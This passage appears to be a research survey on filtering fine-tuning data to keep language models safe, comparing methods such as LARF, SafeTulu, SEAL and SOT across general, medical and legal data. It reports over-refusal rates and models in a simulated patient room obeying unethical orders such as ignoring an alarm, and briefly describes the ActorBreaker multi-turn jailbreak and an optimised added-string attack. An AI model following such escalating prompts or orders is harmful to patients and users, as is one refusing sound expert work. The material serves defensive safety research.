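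Li and colleagues compared their filter, LARF, with random removal. After training on programming examples, the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4 was 22.0% with LARF and 28.0% with random removal for Llama 3, 10.25% and 14.5% for Llama 3.1, and 31.5% and 37.5% for Qwen2.5. After training on mathematics, the ASR with LARF was 0.75 points lower than with random removal for Llama 3 and no lower for Llama 3.1. After training on medical questions, it was less than a point lower for both Llama models and 5.25 points lower for Qwen2.5.

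The gains were small partly because fine-tuning did little damage to safety. Llama 3.1 had an ASR of 13.25% before fine-tuning and 14.5% after training on the randomly reduced programming or mathematics data. A filter could therefore have lowered the ASR by at most 1.25 percentage points, unless it made the model safer than it was before fine-tuning.

### Two kinds of attack on SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues tested SafeTulu against two attacks. The first adds the optimised string to each harmful request, and an attacker can find this string only with access to the model's parameters. For the second, ActorBreaker, the attacker needs only a conversation, which begins with innocent-looking questions about people, organisations or documents connected with the harmful topic and moves towards the harmful request over several turns. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over three training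 runs.

| Model | Attack | Full data | Random removal | SafeTulu | Gain beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Added string | 47.7 | 52.0 | 37.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Conversation | 43.0 | 41.7 | 36.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Added string | 38.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Conversation | 42.7 | 43.3 | 39.7 | 3.6 |
| Olmo 2 1B | Added string | 48.3 | 48.0 | 41.3 | 6.7 |
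| Olmo 2 1B | Conversation | 47.0 | 46.0 | 43.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Added string | 11.7 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conversation | 41.7 | 43.7 | 37.7 | 6.0 |

Reddy and colleagues summarise the result as a reduction of up to 22%, which is the relative fall in ASR for Qwen3, equal to 10.7 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the relative fall was larger, at 40%, but the absolute fall was only 4.7 points, and random removal alone accounted for 2.0 of those.

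Llama 3.1 8B looks fairly safe against the added string, but the conversational attack succeeded about 40% of the time whichever version of the data the model was trained on. SafeTulu's gains against the conversational attack are each only about two standard errors, although all four models improved.

Part of the advantage over random removal may come from refusing more requests in general. On the ORBench over-refusal test, SafeTulu models refused more harmless requests than the random-removal models in three of the four cases: 67.1% against 61.6% for Llama 3.2 1B, 51.1% against 47.7% for Olmo 2 1B, and 66.5% against 63.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. However, only Olmo refused more than the full-data baseline, by 1.6 points.

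### Contaminated data at the same removal rate

Filters can improve safety much more when the dataset contains openly harmful examples. In *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, 10% of the training examples were harmful and each filter removed 20%. The ASRs below are the percentages of 1,000 replies to unseen harmful requests that a language model judged harmful.

| Model | Training task | Full data | Random removal | SEAL | DSIR | SOT |
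|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SlimOrca | 42.6 | 36.0 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AGNews | 29.1 | 23.9 | 28.8 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MetaMathQA | 37.1 | 39.9 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 40.3 | 48.2 | 39.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | SlimOrca | 64.9 | 63.5 | 65.1 | 16.8 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | AGNews | 62.6 | 64.4 | 65.9 | 30.0 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | MetaMathQA | 67.0 | 67.1 | 29.9 | 28.1 | 21.3 |
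| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | 66.5 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 24.2 | 23.1 |

SOT's gain over random removal ranged from 16 to 47 points. Most of this gain probably came from removing the harmful examples rather than from the extra weight SOT gives to some of the others. On SlimOrca with Llama 3.1, a version that only removed examples had an ASR of 20.5%, close to the full method's 19.7%.

The ASR can also change considerably when examples are removed at random. For Llama 3.1, random removal raised the ASR on GSM8K by 7.9 points and lowered it on SlimOrca by 6.6, although the share of harmful examples stayed about the same. With 1,000 test requests, the standard error of such a difference is about 2.2 points, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain these changes. Results evidently vary between training runs, so a 5-point drop in ASR from a single run is weak evidence that a filter works.

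### Removing between 5% and 40% of Tulu 3

To see whether their results depended on removing 20% of the examples, Reddy and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on versions of Tulu 3 with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% removed. They did this with their gradient filter and with the content grader. The table gives the ASR for the added-string attack, with standard errors over three runs.

| Removal rate | Gradient filter | Content grader |
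|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 ± 1.5 | 38.0 ± 1.5 |
| 5% | 35.0 ± 1.5 | 36.3 ± 1.9 |
| 10% | 33.7 ± 1.2 | 35.0 ± 1.5 |
| 20% | 30.3 ± 0.3 | 39.0 ± 1.6 |
| 40% | 39.0 ± 0.6 | 43.0 ± 2.5 |

The safety gained per percentage point of data removed is the change in safety between two removal rates divided by the difference between those rates. The standard error of the change is √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors at the two rates.

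| Step (gradient filter) | Change in ASR | Standard error of change | Change per percentage point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 5% | −3.0 | 2.2 | −0.60 |
| 5% to 10% | −1.3 | 1.9 | −0.27 |
| 10% to 20% | −3.3 | 1.2 | −0.33 |
| 20% to 40% | +8.7 | 0.7 | +0.43 |

Removing the first 5% of examples seems to improve safety the most per example removed, as expected if the filter ranks examples well. But the change over that first 5% is only 1.4 standard errors, so the sweep can't establish that the first examples matter more than later ones. The total fall from 0% to 20% removed is much clearer, at 7.7 points, or almost five standard errors.

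The 8.7-point rise after 20% is also clear. The standard error at 20% may be too small, because three runs can agree closely by chance. But pooling the variation across all five removal rates gives a standard error of about 1.1 points for each average and 1.6 for a difference, so the rise is still more than five standard errors from zero. At 40%, the model was about as easy to attack as one trained on all the data, even though more than 375,000 examples had been removed.

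The content grader gave its lowest ASR when it removed 10% of the data, but the 3-point improvement is again only 1.4 standard errors. When it removed 40%, ASR was 5 points above the full-data baseline, or 1.7 standard errors.

Reddy and colleagues measured the SafeTulu models' performance in mathematics, code and general tasks only at 20% removal, not at the other rates in this sweep. If task performance falls faster as more data is removed, 10% could be a better choice than 20%, even though the resulting model is less safe, but if performance hardly changes, 20% is better.

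### Why heavy removal can undo the safety gain

Reddy and colleagues suggest that a filter eventually runs out of examples that weaken safety and begins to remove ones that support it. They use this to explain why the content grader reached its lowest ASR when 10% of the data was removed. The gradient filter kept improving until 20%, so they conclude that it finds more damaging examples.

The examples the filter removed make this plausible. When it removed 20% of all examples, it removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, two collections meant to make models safer. One removed example pairs a request about trading illegal pornography with a one-sentence refusal. A comparable example that the filter kept refuses to help with dogfighting, then offers to discuss legal ways to spend time with dogs. The removed WildJailbreak examples were also 21% shorter than the kept ones, which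 is consistent with the filter tending to remove plain refusals, though WildJailbreak also contains examples that are not refusals.

This filter probably flags some refusals because it compares each example only with unsafe answers. A refusal to discuss a crime and an answer that explains the crime follow similar prompts, so training on them may change the model in partly similar ways. He and colleagues' filter also subtracts each example's similarity to refusals, which would cancel much of this overlap.

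SOT had the same problem in a test that left out the trusted task data and used only the comparison with harmful data. The filter gave a low weight to a polite refusal to reveal a singer's home address. Llama 3.1 trained on the SlimOrca examples chosen this way had an ASR of 44.1%, slightly worse than the 42.6% for the full dataset. Selecting examples with only the trusted data gave 22.4%, and using both gave 19.7%.

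Still, nobody has tested whether losing refusals caused the rise at 40%. Reddy and colleagues did not report which examples the 40% version had lost, or train a version that kept the refusals. The results at 20% also complicate the explanation, because the ASR was lowest there even though the filter had already removed about two-fifths of both safety collections. At that rate, the benefit of removing risky examples must have outweighed any harm from losing the refusals. As an illustration only, if the filter continued to remove safety examples at twice the overall rate, it would take about 80% of them at a removal rate of 40%, and the balance could change.

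Repetition is another possible cause. If every version trained for the same number of steps, the model saw each remaining example about 1.25 times as often at 20% removal as with the full data, and about 1.67 times as often at 40%. Any damaging examples the filter missed would then have had more influence. A version with 40% of the data removed at random would help separate this effect from the loss of refusals, but the sweep did not include one.

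With Alpaca and Dolly, removing far more data than in the Tulu 3 sweep did not undo the gain in safety. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on only the 1,000 lowest-risk examples from each dataset, discarding at least 90% of the data. The model's ASR on DirectHarm4 was 1.5% for Alpaca and 2.0% for Dolly, compared with 12.75% before fine-tuning and about 37% after training on 1,000 random examples. The difference from the Tulu 3 results could be because Alpaca and Dolly are general instruction datasets with no large collections of safety examples to lose, or because DataShield's score takes refusals into account.

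A developer whose dataset includes safety training therefore has more reason to be careful with high removal rates than one fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers. Zhang and colleagues did not measure what their models learned from the 1,000 lowest-risk examples. Many of the low-risk Dolly answers are only a few words long, so a model trained on them may be very safe but a poor assistant.

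### Keeping 20% of a contaminated dataset

Shen and colleagues measured safety and task performance separately at several removal rates. They fine-tuned Merlinite 7B on REDORCA, in which about a fifth of the examples are potentially unsafe. To save computation, they learned SEAL's ranking of the examples with a smaller model, either Pythia 2.8B or Phi-3 Mini.

The table shows the gain in win rate over the full-data baseline, in points. The safety column averages the gains on two tests, one of helpful and harmless dialogue and one of harmful requests. The task column shows the gain on the SlimOrca test.

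| Removal rate | Selection | Safety | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Random | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| 20% | SEAL, ranked by Pythia | +15.7 | +4.8 |
| 20% | SEAL, ranked by Phi-3 | +19.1 | +5.8 |
| 80% | Random | +15.2 | +2.9 |
| 80% | SEAL, ranked by Pythia | +14.5 | +4.7 |
| 80% | SEAL, ranked by Phi-3 | +14.2 | +3.3 |

Task performance fell slightly as more data was removed. Raising the removal rate from 20% to 80% lowered it by 2.5 points with the Phi-3 ranking, 0.1 with the Pythia ranking and 2.1 with random removal. With SEAL, a model trained on a fifth of the data still outperformed one trained on all of it. Shen and colleagues also report that it outperformed the model before fine-tuning, so it had learned something from the remaining examples.

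With 20% of the data removed, SEAL's safety gain was 11 to 14 points larger than that of random removal, but with 80% removed, it was about a point smaller. Removing 80% at random cut the number of potentially unsafe examples from 22,000 to about 4,400 and the number of training updates from 5,250 to 1,050, which was evidently enough to preserve as much safety as SEAL did.

Fine-tuning on a random 20% of the data took 3 hours, whereas SEAL needed another 14 to 20 hours to rank the examples first. SEAL's gain in task win rate was 0.4 to 1.8 points larger than random selection's, a difference that is probably within the margin of error.

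The unsafe examples in REDORCA probably weakened the full-data baseline, so these results don't show that a developer can discard 80% of a clean dataset with little loss in task performance.

### How a combined score can hide a loss

The SOT researchers varied the share of the data that their filter kept from 10% to 90%, using Llama 3.1 8B and 5,000 SlimOrca examples, a tenth of them harmful. The results look remarkably stable, with a score of about 0.8 throughout. But this score combines safety and task performance:

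combined score = ½ × (rating / 5 + 1 − ASR).

The rating is the judge's average grade for the task, from 1 to 5, and the ASR is a fraction between 0 and 1. A model with a rating of 4.0 and an ASR of 20% scores 0.8, and so does a model with a rating of 3.25 and an ASR of 5%. A developer who saw only the combined score would not notice that the second model was much worse at its task.

For classification, the formula uses accuracy in place of the rating. In the same researchers' results, DSIR lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy on AGNews by almost 12 points, but the combined score rose from 0.793 to 0.833 because the ASR fell by 20 points. The score also rose for Qwen3 on GSM8K, from 0.557 to 0.690, even though DSIR caused a large performance loss.

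The flat curve could therefore mean that neither safety nor task performance changed much, or that one improved while the other declined. Task performance could well decline when the model trains on only 500 examples. A short run would also change the model less, so a combined score could stay high partly because the model kept its original refusals.

SOT's gain in safety should level off early. It ranked nearly all of the 500 harmful examples close to the top, so a low removal rate was enough to catch them. Removing more data after that discards legitimate training examples.

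A filter can avoid some of this loss by adapting the removal rate to the data. *GradShield* (2026) describes a filter that searches for a cutoff in the risk scores instead of removing a fixed share of examples. The tests used 1,000 examples that mixed dialogue summaries with harmful material, and the harmful share ranged from 10% to 90%. One search was enough when the share was 10% or 30%. At 90%, two searches reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 25%, and the paper reports that task performance remained high. A cutoff is harder to find in clean data, where there may be no clear gap between examples that weaken safety and the rest.

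### A worked decision

Suppose two developers want to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on Tulu 3. One is building a public chatbot, and the other is building an internal tool that only a few employees will use to check calculations. Both need to decide whether to remove 20% of the data with Reddy and colleagues' filter.

Let w be the number of points of task performance that a developer would give up to lower the ASR by one point. With A for the ASR and P for the task score, the net value of choosing examples with the filter instead of at random is

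w × (A_random − A_filtered) − (P_random − P_filtered).

The chatbot's developer might set w at 1, and the internal tool's developer at 0.1. These values depend on each developer's judgement of the stakes and can't be determined by experiment. The table applies both values to SafeTulu and, for comparison, to three cases with larger gains or losses. For SafeTulu, it uses results from GSM8K, the test on which the model lost the most compared with random removal.

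| Filter and model | Task | ASR points gained | Task points lost | Public chatbot (w = 1) | Internal tool (w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTulu, Llama 3.1 8B, added string | GSM8K | 2.7 | 0.8 | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| SafeTulu, Llama 3.1 8B, conversation | GSM8K | 6.0 | 0.8 | +5.2 | −0.2 |
| He and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B, added string | GSM8K | 4.7 | 8.4 | −3.7 | −7.9 |
| DSIR, Llama 3.1 8B | AGNews | 14.9 | 10.7 | +4.2 | −9.2 |
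| SOT, Llama 3.1 8B | AGNews | 18.5 | 0.5 | +18.0 | +1.4 |

Based on these numbers, the chatbot's developer should use SafeTulu, but the internal tool's developer should not. The conversational attack is more relevant to a chatbot with private parameters, because users can try it without access to the parameters. Its result is also the stronger evidence for filtering, at +5.2 with a standard error of about 2.8.

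For the internal tool, the 0.8-point loss on GSM8K has a standard error of 1.2, so there may be no real loss. The developer could reasonably skip the filter to save the work of scoring the data, but the experiment does not show that filtering harms the model.

Both developers would otherwise use the full dataset, so they should also compare SafeTulu with it. With SafeTulu, the ASR under the added-string attack is 4.7 points lower and the GSM8K score is 1.0 point lower. The net value is +3.7 for the chatbot and −0.5 for the internal tool, so neither developer's decision changes.

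The other rows show that the choice of filter can matter more than the developer's priorities. On the news-sorting task, DSIR suits only a developer with a high w, while SOT does better whether w is high or low. He and colleagues' filter does badly in both cases on Llama 3.2 1B, but chance could explain the GSM8K loss behind that result.

The same reasoning applies to the removal rate. In the Tulu 3 sweep on Llama 3.2 1B, raising the rate from 10% to 20% lowered the ASR by 3.3 points. That change is worthwhile for the chatbot if task performance falls by less than 3.3 points, and for the internal tool if it falls by less than 0.33 points. Neither developer can tell whether it is worthwhile without task scores at both rates. Raising the rate from 20% to 40% made the model less safe, so only an improvement in task performance could justify it.

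A developer with a firm limit on acceptable risk can't decide whether to release a model from the net value alone. Filtering Dolly lowered Llama 3's ASR on DirectHarm4 by 19 points, which would outweigh most of the measured task losses for the public chatbot. But a chatbot that still answers 60% of direct harmful requests is unsafe to release, so its developer would need another defence even if the filter was worth using.

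## Medical, legal and other specialist data

Filtering could reduce performance more in medicine, law or finance than on general instruction data, because expert examples are scarce and a good professional answer can resemble the unsafe answers that filters are meant to remove. Researchers have measured only small losses, and some filtered models did better than the full-data baseline. However, most of the medical tests used multiple-choice or short answers, and the experiments with open-ended answers used datasets that contained known unsafe material. None of these studies tested whether removing flagged examples from a clean set of long expert answers makes the model's advice shallower.

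### Scarcity and resemblance

Public datasets with expert answers can be small. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) combined two medical datasets, one of exam questions for doctors and one of expert-labelled research questions, to get 9,502 training examples. Removing 20% would leave about 7,600. Replacing removed examples is expensive. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five licensed clinicians checked 25,000 medical answers, and each answer went through three rounds of review.

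Whether a 20% cut costs more on a small dataset depends on how fast the model is still improving. Suppose its error rate E falls with the number of examples N as

E = c N^(−α),

where c and α are constants. Keeping 80% of the examples multiplies the error by 0.8^(−α), whatever the size of the dataset. If α is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the error grows by about 7%. A model with plenty of data and an error rate of 10% would go to 10.7%, while one with little data and an error rate of 40% would go to 42.8%. The second model loses four times as many percentage points from the same cut.

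An average score can also hide the loss of a rare topic. If three examples in a dataset cover one rare disease, removing 20% of the dataset at random removes all three about 0.8% of the time (0.2³). A filter tends to give similar examples similar scores, so it is more likely to keep or remove them together. If it always treated them alike, it could remove all three up to 20% of the time. If a test has only one question about that disease, losing those examples would barely change the average score.

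Some filters also count professional advice as harmful. LARF, the filter from Li and colleagues, includes requests for tailored financial advice among the harmful requests in its reference set. An example scores higher the more it resembles answers that give the advice and lower the more it resembles refusals, so a qualified adviser's answer about a client's pension could score high. Li and colleagues did not test LARF on financial data.

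Medical answers have the same problem. In one example printed by Shi and colleagues, a patient with pain and a swollen neck 36 hours after root canal treatment asked an online doctor whether to fly and go diving. The doctor explained the probable infection, prescribed an antibiotic and painkillers with exact doses, and said there was no need to postpone the trip. A language model gave this answer the worst possible score for harm. Part of the criticism would be fair whoever gave the answer, because it made too little of the swelling. But under the scoring criteria, it is also a risk for an AI system to name a drug and a personal dose, which is ordinary work for a doctor who has examined the patient.

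### How a content grader scores advice

The content grader that Reddy and colleagues used as a baseline penalises specialist content more directly. Its rubric, which comes from work on pre-training data, runs from 0 (safe for everyone, including children) to 5. Medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer or professional endorsement gets a 2 ("slightly unsafe"). Detailed advice of this kind that could lead to harm gets a 4 ("clearly unsafe"), the same score as slurs and extremist beliefs. A brief mention of self-harm or a crime gets a 3, which would cover a good deal of psychiatry and criminal law. The grader assigns the highest score that applies and has no criterion for whether the advice is correct.

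Three invented answers to a question about paracetamol and liver disease show how the score can rise as answers become more useful to a pharmacist. The first tells the user to ask a doctor and would probably get a 0 or a 1. The second gives a lower daily limit without a disclaimer and would get a 2. The third sets out a dosing schedule for different body weights and degrees of liver damage, and could get a 4 because a reader who misapplied it might come to harm.

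In Tulu 3, the filter probably removed everything that the grader had marked above 0. It then seems to have filled its quota at random from the zeros, taking about 15.5% of them, its rate for the mathematics collections. If x is the share of Tulu 3 that scored 1 or more, then

x + 0.155 (1 − x) = 0.20,

which gives an x of about 5%, or 50,000 examples. Any advice that the grader had marked down for lacking a disclaimer would be among them.

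Such advice is presumably a small part of a general collection, but it could make up most of a dataset of clinical or legal answers. A 20% cut would then remove the answers marked 4 first, and those are the most detailed. The rubric is reasonable for a chatbot that children might use, and Reddy and colleagues did not propose it for medical data.

They suggested a different approach for medical assistants but did not test it. Their unsafe reference answers are labelled by type of harm, so a developer could remove only the examples closest to an answer labelled "Endangering Public Health". This would spare unrelated data, but the examples closest to harmful health advice may well include a lot of sound health advice, so the filter could mainly remove what the assistant most needs to learn.

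### Medical questions with short answers

Li and colleagues also tested LARF and other filters on PubMedQA, the set of questions about medical research, again removing 2,000 of 10,000 examples. The table gives accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4, both in percent.

| Model | Measure | Random removal | LARF | SEAL | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | 76.5 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
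| Llama 3 8B | ASR | 29.25 | 28.75 | 27.75 | 32.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 76.5 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASR | 11.00 | 10.25 | 18.00 | 20.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy | 75.7 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ASR | 25.75 | 20.50 | 23.00 | 22.50 |

Accuracy hardly changed. The filtered scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that the test had 500 questions. If so, the largest difference from random removal is three or four questions. LARF's safety gains were also small, except for Qwen2.5. Results for larger models were similarly mixed. LARF lowered the ASR by 6 points for Qwen2.5 72B, but by less than a point for Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3 70B.

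With Llama 3.1, SEAL left the model 7 points less safe than random removal did, and the gradient filter left it 9.5 points less safe. These are single runs, but a developer with similar results would have given up a fifth of the medical data and ended up with a less safe model than random removal would have produced.

PubMedQA is a poor test of whether filtering damages expert answers. Its training answers are short, so it has few of the long, structured ones that LARF flags in other datasets. The test asks for a yes, no or maybe, so a model could become much worse at explaining the evidence and still answer correctly. The light training that Li and colleagues used would also have limited any loss.

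Reddy and colleagues' tests of SafeTulu, the filtered version of Tulu 3, included MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Full data | Random removal | Content grader | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 27.4 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.3 | 21.4 | 21.6 | 19.8 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 22.6 | 22.4 | 22.8 | 23.0 |
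| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 45.9 |

Guessing would score 20% if the questions have five options, or 25% if they have four. The three small models scored close to that, so their results are almost no evidence about the effect of filtering. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher, and neither filter reduced its score, even though the content grader penalizes medical advice. But Tulu 3 is a general collection, and the model probably learned most of its medicine before fine-tuning. The result is reassuring for developers who filter general data, but it has little bearing on filtering a dataset meant to teach medicine.

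### Legal questions

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* tested the SOT filter on LegalBench-QA, a set of legal questions and answers. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and the same set-up as in their other tasks, with 500 harmful conversations among the 5,000 training examples and a removal rate of 20%. A language model again judged the answers.

| Training data | Quality of legal answers (1–5) | Harmful replies (%) |
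|---|---|---|
| Full data | 3.810 | 25.9 |
| Random removal | 3.838 | 28.8 |
| SEAL | 3.836 | 30.7 |
| SAFT | 3.817 | 30.0 |
| DSIR | 3.935 | 17.5 |
| SOT | 3.865 | 10.5 |

SOT cut harmful replies by more than half without reducing quality. Random removal also preserved quality, so this task didn't need all 5,000 examples. Filtering with DSIR produced the best legal answers, although it had badly harmed the sorting of news stories. Legal text has a distinctive vocabulary, so a filter that compares wording should easily distinguish a question about a contract from a conversation about drugs or abuse.

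That also limits the experiment as a test of specialist filtering. Up to half of the examples the filters removed could have been material that no law firm would want in its training data. The filters also removed at least 500 legal examples, and the ratings didn't fall, but a language model may not detect when an answer omits an exception or a time limit that a lawyer would look for. Removing examples with SEAL and SAFT did not improve safety.

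### Medical answers that clinicians had reviewed

Shi and colleagues tested filtering on open-ended medical advice, with answers from real doctors. They started with about 100,000 conversations from HealthCareMagic, an online consultation service. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, scored every answer for risk to patients, and only 27.7% came out as relatively safe. They had the same model rewrite 45,000 of the answers to be more cautious, and then divided the data into three parts with no questions in common:

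- a trusted set of 25,000 rewritten answers that clinicians had checked;
- a candidate pool of 20,000 unchecked rewritten answers and 5,000 original ones with high risk scores;
- 50,000 original answers that went unscreened into the task data.

Their method, S-BDS, is a version of SEAL. If σᵢ is the weight that SEAL learns for each of the N candidates, S-BDS adds to the objective the term

λ Σᵢ (σᵢ/N) log(σᵢ/N),

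which is smallest when all the weights are equal. A larger λ therefore spreads the weight more evenly. Without this term, SEAL had put 42% of the total weight on 5% of the examples in REDORCA, the mixed dataset from its original tests. With it, the figure was 13%. This matters because a filter that removes 20% of the data works at the bottom of the ranking, where SEAL's weights are all close to zero and their order means little.

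S-BDS uses the simpler version of SEAL, which could penalize specialist facts the model has not yet learned. The trusted set reduces this risk somewhat because it consists of medical answers from the same source.

The table compares models trained on the whole pool with models trained on 80% of it. The Health Score comes from HealthBench, where GPT-4 checks open-ended answers against criteria that physicians wrote. The safe rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged safe on a set of 466 patient questions.

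| Training data | Health Score, Llama 3.1 8B | Health Score, Qwen3 8B | Safe rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Safe rate, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 15.10 | 30.78 | 57.30 | 79.83 |
| Random removal | 14.58 | 31.23 | 62.88 | 81.76 |
| DSIR | 16.99 | 32.42 | 62.66 | 81.33 |
| LESS | 16.45 | 31.34 | 63.09 | 81.97 |
| SEAL | 18.85 | 31.32 | 64.67 | 82.62 |
| S-BDS | 19.04 | 31.78 | 69.31 | 85.62 |

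Compared with random removal, S-BDS raised the Health Score by 4.5 points for Llama 3.1 and 0.6 for Qwen3, and the safe rate by 6.4 and 3.9 points respectively. If the two sets of judgements were independent, those safety gains would be about 2.1 and 1.6 standard errors. Each model had only one training run. Clinicians who reviewed 480 of the answers agreed with GPT-4's verdict on 88.8% of them. The gains don't seem to come from refusals, because most answers gave limited information with a warning or a referral.

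HealthBench tests depth much better than a multiple-choice exam does, so this is the most relevant evidence that filtering can leave medical advice intact. But the set-up favored the filters. The pool held 5,000 high-risk answers and each method removed exactly 5,000 answers, so a perfect filter would have removed none of the rewritten ones. Many of the high-risk answers were also poor training examples, and removing something like a careless prescription can make a model both safer and better at medicine.

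### Why the unscreened data stayed in

For the final model, Shi and colleagues did not rely on the filtered data alone. They combined the trusted set and the selected candidates into a safety set, and kept the 50,000 unscreened answers as a separate component, to preserve coverage of medicine. They also cite earlier findings that too much safety-oriented training can cause over-refusal or a loss of ability. A weight ρ sets the balance:

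loss = ρ × (average loss on the safety set) + (1 − ρ) × (average loss on the unscreened data).

| ρ | Health Score, Llama 3.1 8B | Health Score, Qwen3 8B | Safe rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Safe rate, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.94 | 33.46 | 37.98 | 69.74 |
| 0.25 | 20.51 | 33.89 | 42.71 | 71.89 |
| 0.5 | 21.28 | 34.20 | 55.58 | 78.54 |
| 0.75 | 20.10 | 33.19 | 64.16 | 82.62 |
| 1 | 19.80 | 33.02 | 74.68 | 86.27 |

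All the models trained for the same number of steps. Adding safety data improved both scores up to an equal mix. Beyond that, the safety score kept rising while the Health Score fell. Training on only the doctors' original answers gave nearly the same Health Score as training on only the cautious ones. The benefit of combining them fits the argument about coverage, but it could also come from seeing more distinct examples and fewer repeats.

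Compared with using an equal mix, dropping the unscreened data lowered Llama 3.1's Health Score by 1.5 points and raised its safety by 19.1 points. For Qwen3, Health Score fell by 1.2 points and safety rose by 7.7. A developer willing to give up one point of Health Score for each point of safety should drop the unscreened data for both models. One willing to give up only a tenth of a point should drop it for Llama 3.1 but keep it for Qwen3.

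### General refusals and professional conduct

Most tests of safety filters measure whether a model refuses requests that anyone would recognise as harmful, such as a request for malware. A model can do well on these tests and still behave unsafely in professional work, or the reverse. Safe professional conduct includes admitting uncertainty about a diagnosis, sending a patient to hospital in time, and declining to help a client hide assets.

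Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested five publicly available specialist models for both general and domain-specific safety. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Model | Field | General requests | General requests with added string | Harmful requests in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
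| Llama 2 7B | Medicine | 0 | 31 | 28.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Law | 0 | 66 | 17.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Finance | 0 | 62 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Medicine | 1 | 36 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Finance | 21 | 66 | 71.8 |

All three Llama 2 models refused every harmful general request without an added string, but the medical model complied with more than a quarter of the harmful medical requests. A developer who tested only those general requests would have missed this. The medical model had the highest compliance rate of the three within its own field, even though it was the hardest to attack with an added string. These rates aren't strictly comparable because each field has different test questions, and they don't show how much of the harmful compliance came from fine-tuning.

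The two kinds of safety are also partly related. Chhabra and colleagues took the direction associated with refusal in the original Llama 2 and added it to the medical model's weights. This reduced compliance with harmful medical requests from 28.8% to 11.6% without using any medical safety data. In the finance model, the same repair lowered the added-string rate by 15 points and changed the answers to only about two of the 142 financial requests.

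Paramkusham tested three small models before and after fine-tuning on medicine, finance or law. The tests measured whether the models refused general harmful requests and whether they gave truthful answers to questions where people often repeat a false belief. On the truthfulness test, scored from 0 to 1, Gemma 2 2B lost 0.056 to 0.069 after training on medicine or finance, while Llama 3.2 1B gained about 0.02 after training on law or finance. The attack success rate for the models with safety training rose by only 3.3 points on average. Truthfulness is only one part of professional conduct, but a model that gives less truthful advice is a danger to clients even if it still refuses to write malware.

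Medical training does not seem to make models follow medical ethics either. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room and issued 270 unethical instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases. Fourteen medical models were not significantly safer overall than their general-purpose counterparts. Models refused plausible-sounding instructions, such as to change the settings on a device, less often than openly destructive ones.

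The safety figures for PubMedQA and LegalBench-QA come from general harmful requests, so they don't measure whether the filtered models gave safer medical or legal advice. Shi and colleagues measured safety towards patients but not whether models refused general harmful requests. None of these experiments would have detected a filter that did well on one kind of safety and badly on the other.

### When the loss is worth accepting

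The case for filtering is strongest when a model will advise the public and its training data comes from an unchecked source, such as old online consultations. Patients often can't recognise bad advice, and an unsafe answer in the dataset is usually also a bad example of the task. Shi and colleagues' results support filtering here, but they guided their filter with 25,000 clinician-reviewed answers, which few developers could afford. Their safe rate also gives full credit to refusals, so it doesn't measure the harm of excessive caution to patients who have no access to a doctor and may need a direct answer.

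The case for filtering is much weaker for a small, clean dataset that experts wrote for other experts. A hospital pharmacist needs the doses that a patient-safety rubric would flag, and can check them. On PubMedQA, LARF raised Llama 3's safety score by only half a point, which would not justify losing even a little depth. One can still argue for filtering because nobody has measured such a loss, and professionals in a hurry also rely on confident answers. If the tool is open to many users, refusing harmful general requests matters too. A developer should first test whether fine-tuning on the full dataset weakens safety, on both general and professional requests, and filter only if it does.

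Before a developer removes flagged examples, an expert can review a random sample to estimate how many are sound. Suppose a filter flags 2,000 of 10,000 legal answers, and a lawyer reads 100 of the flagged answers at random and finds five that give bad advice. The true share of bad answers among those flagged is then probably between 2% and 11%, so the filter would discard at least 1,700 sound answers to remove between 40 and 220 bad ones. The lawyer can't tell which of the sound answers weaken the model's refusals, so measuring the safety benefit of the filter still requires training the model with and without the flagged answers.

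## Ways to keep useful examples and still limit the damage to safety

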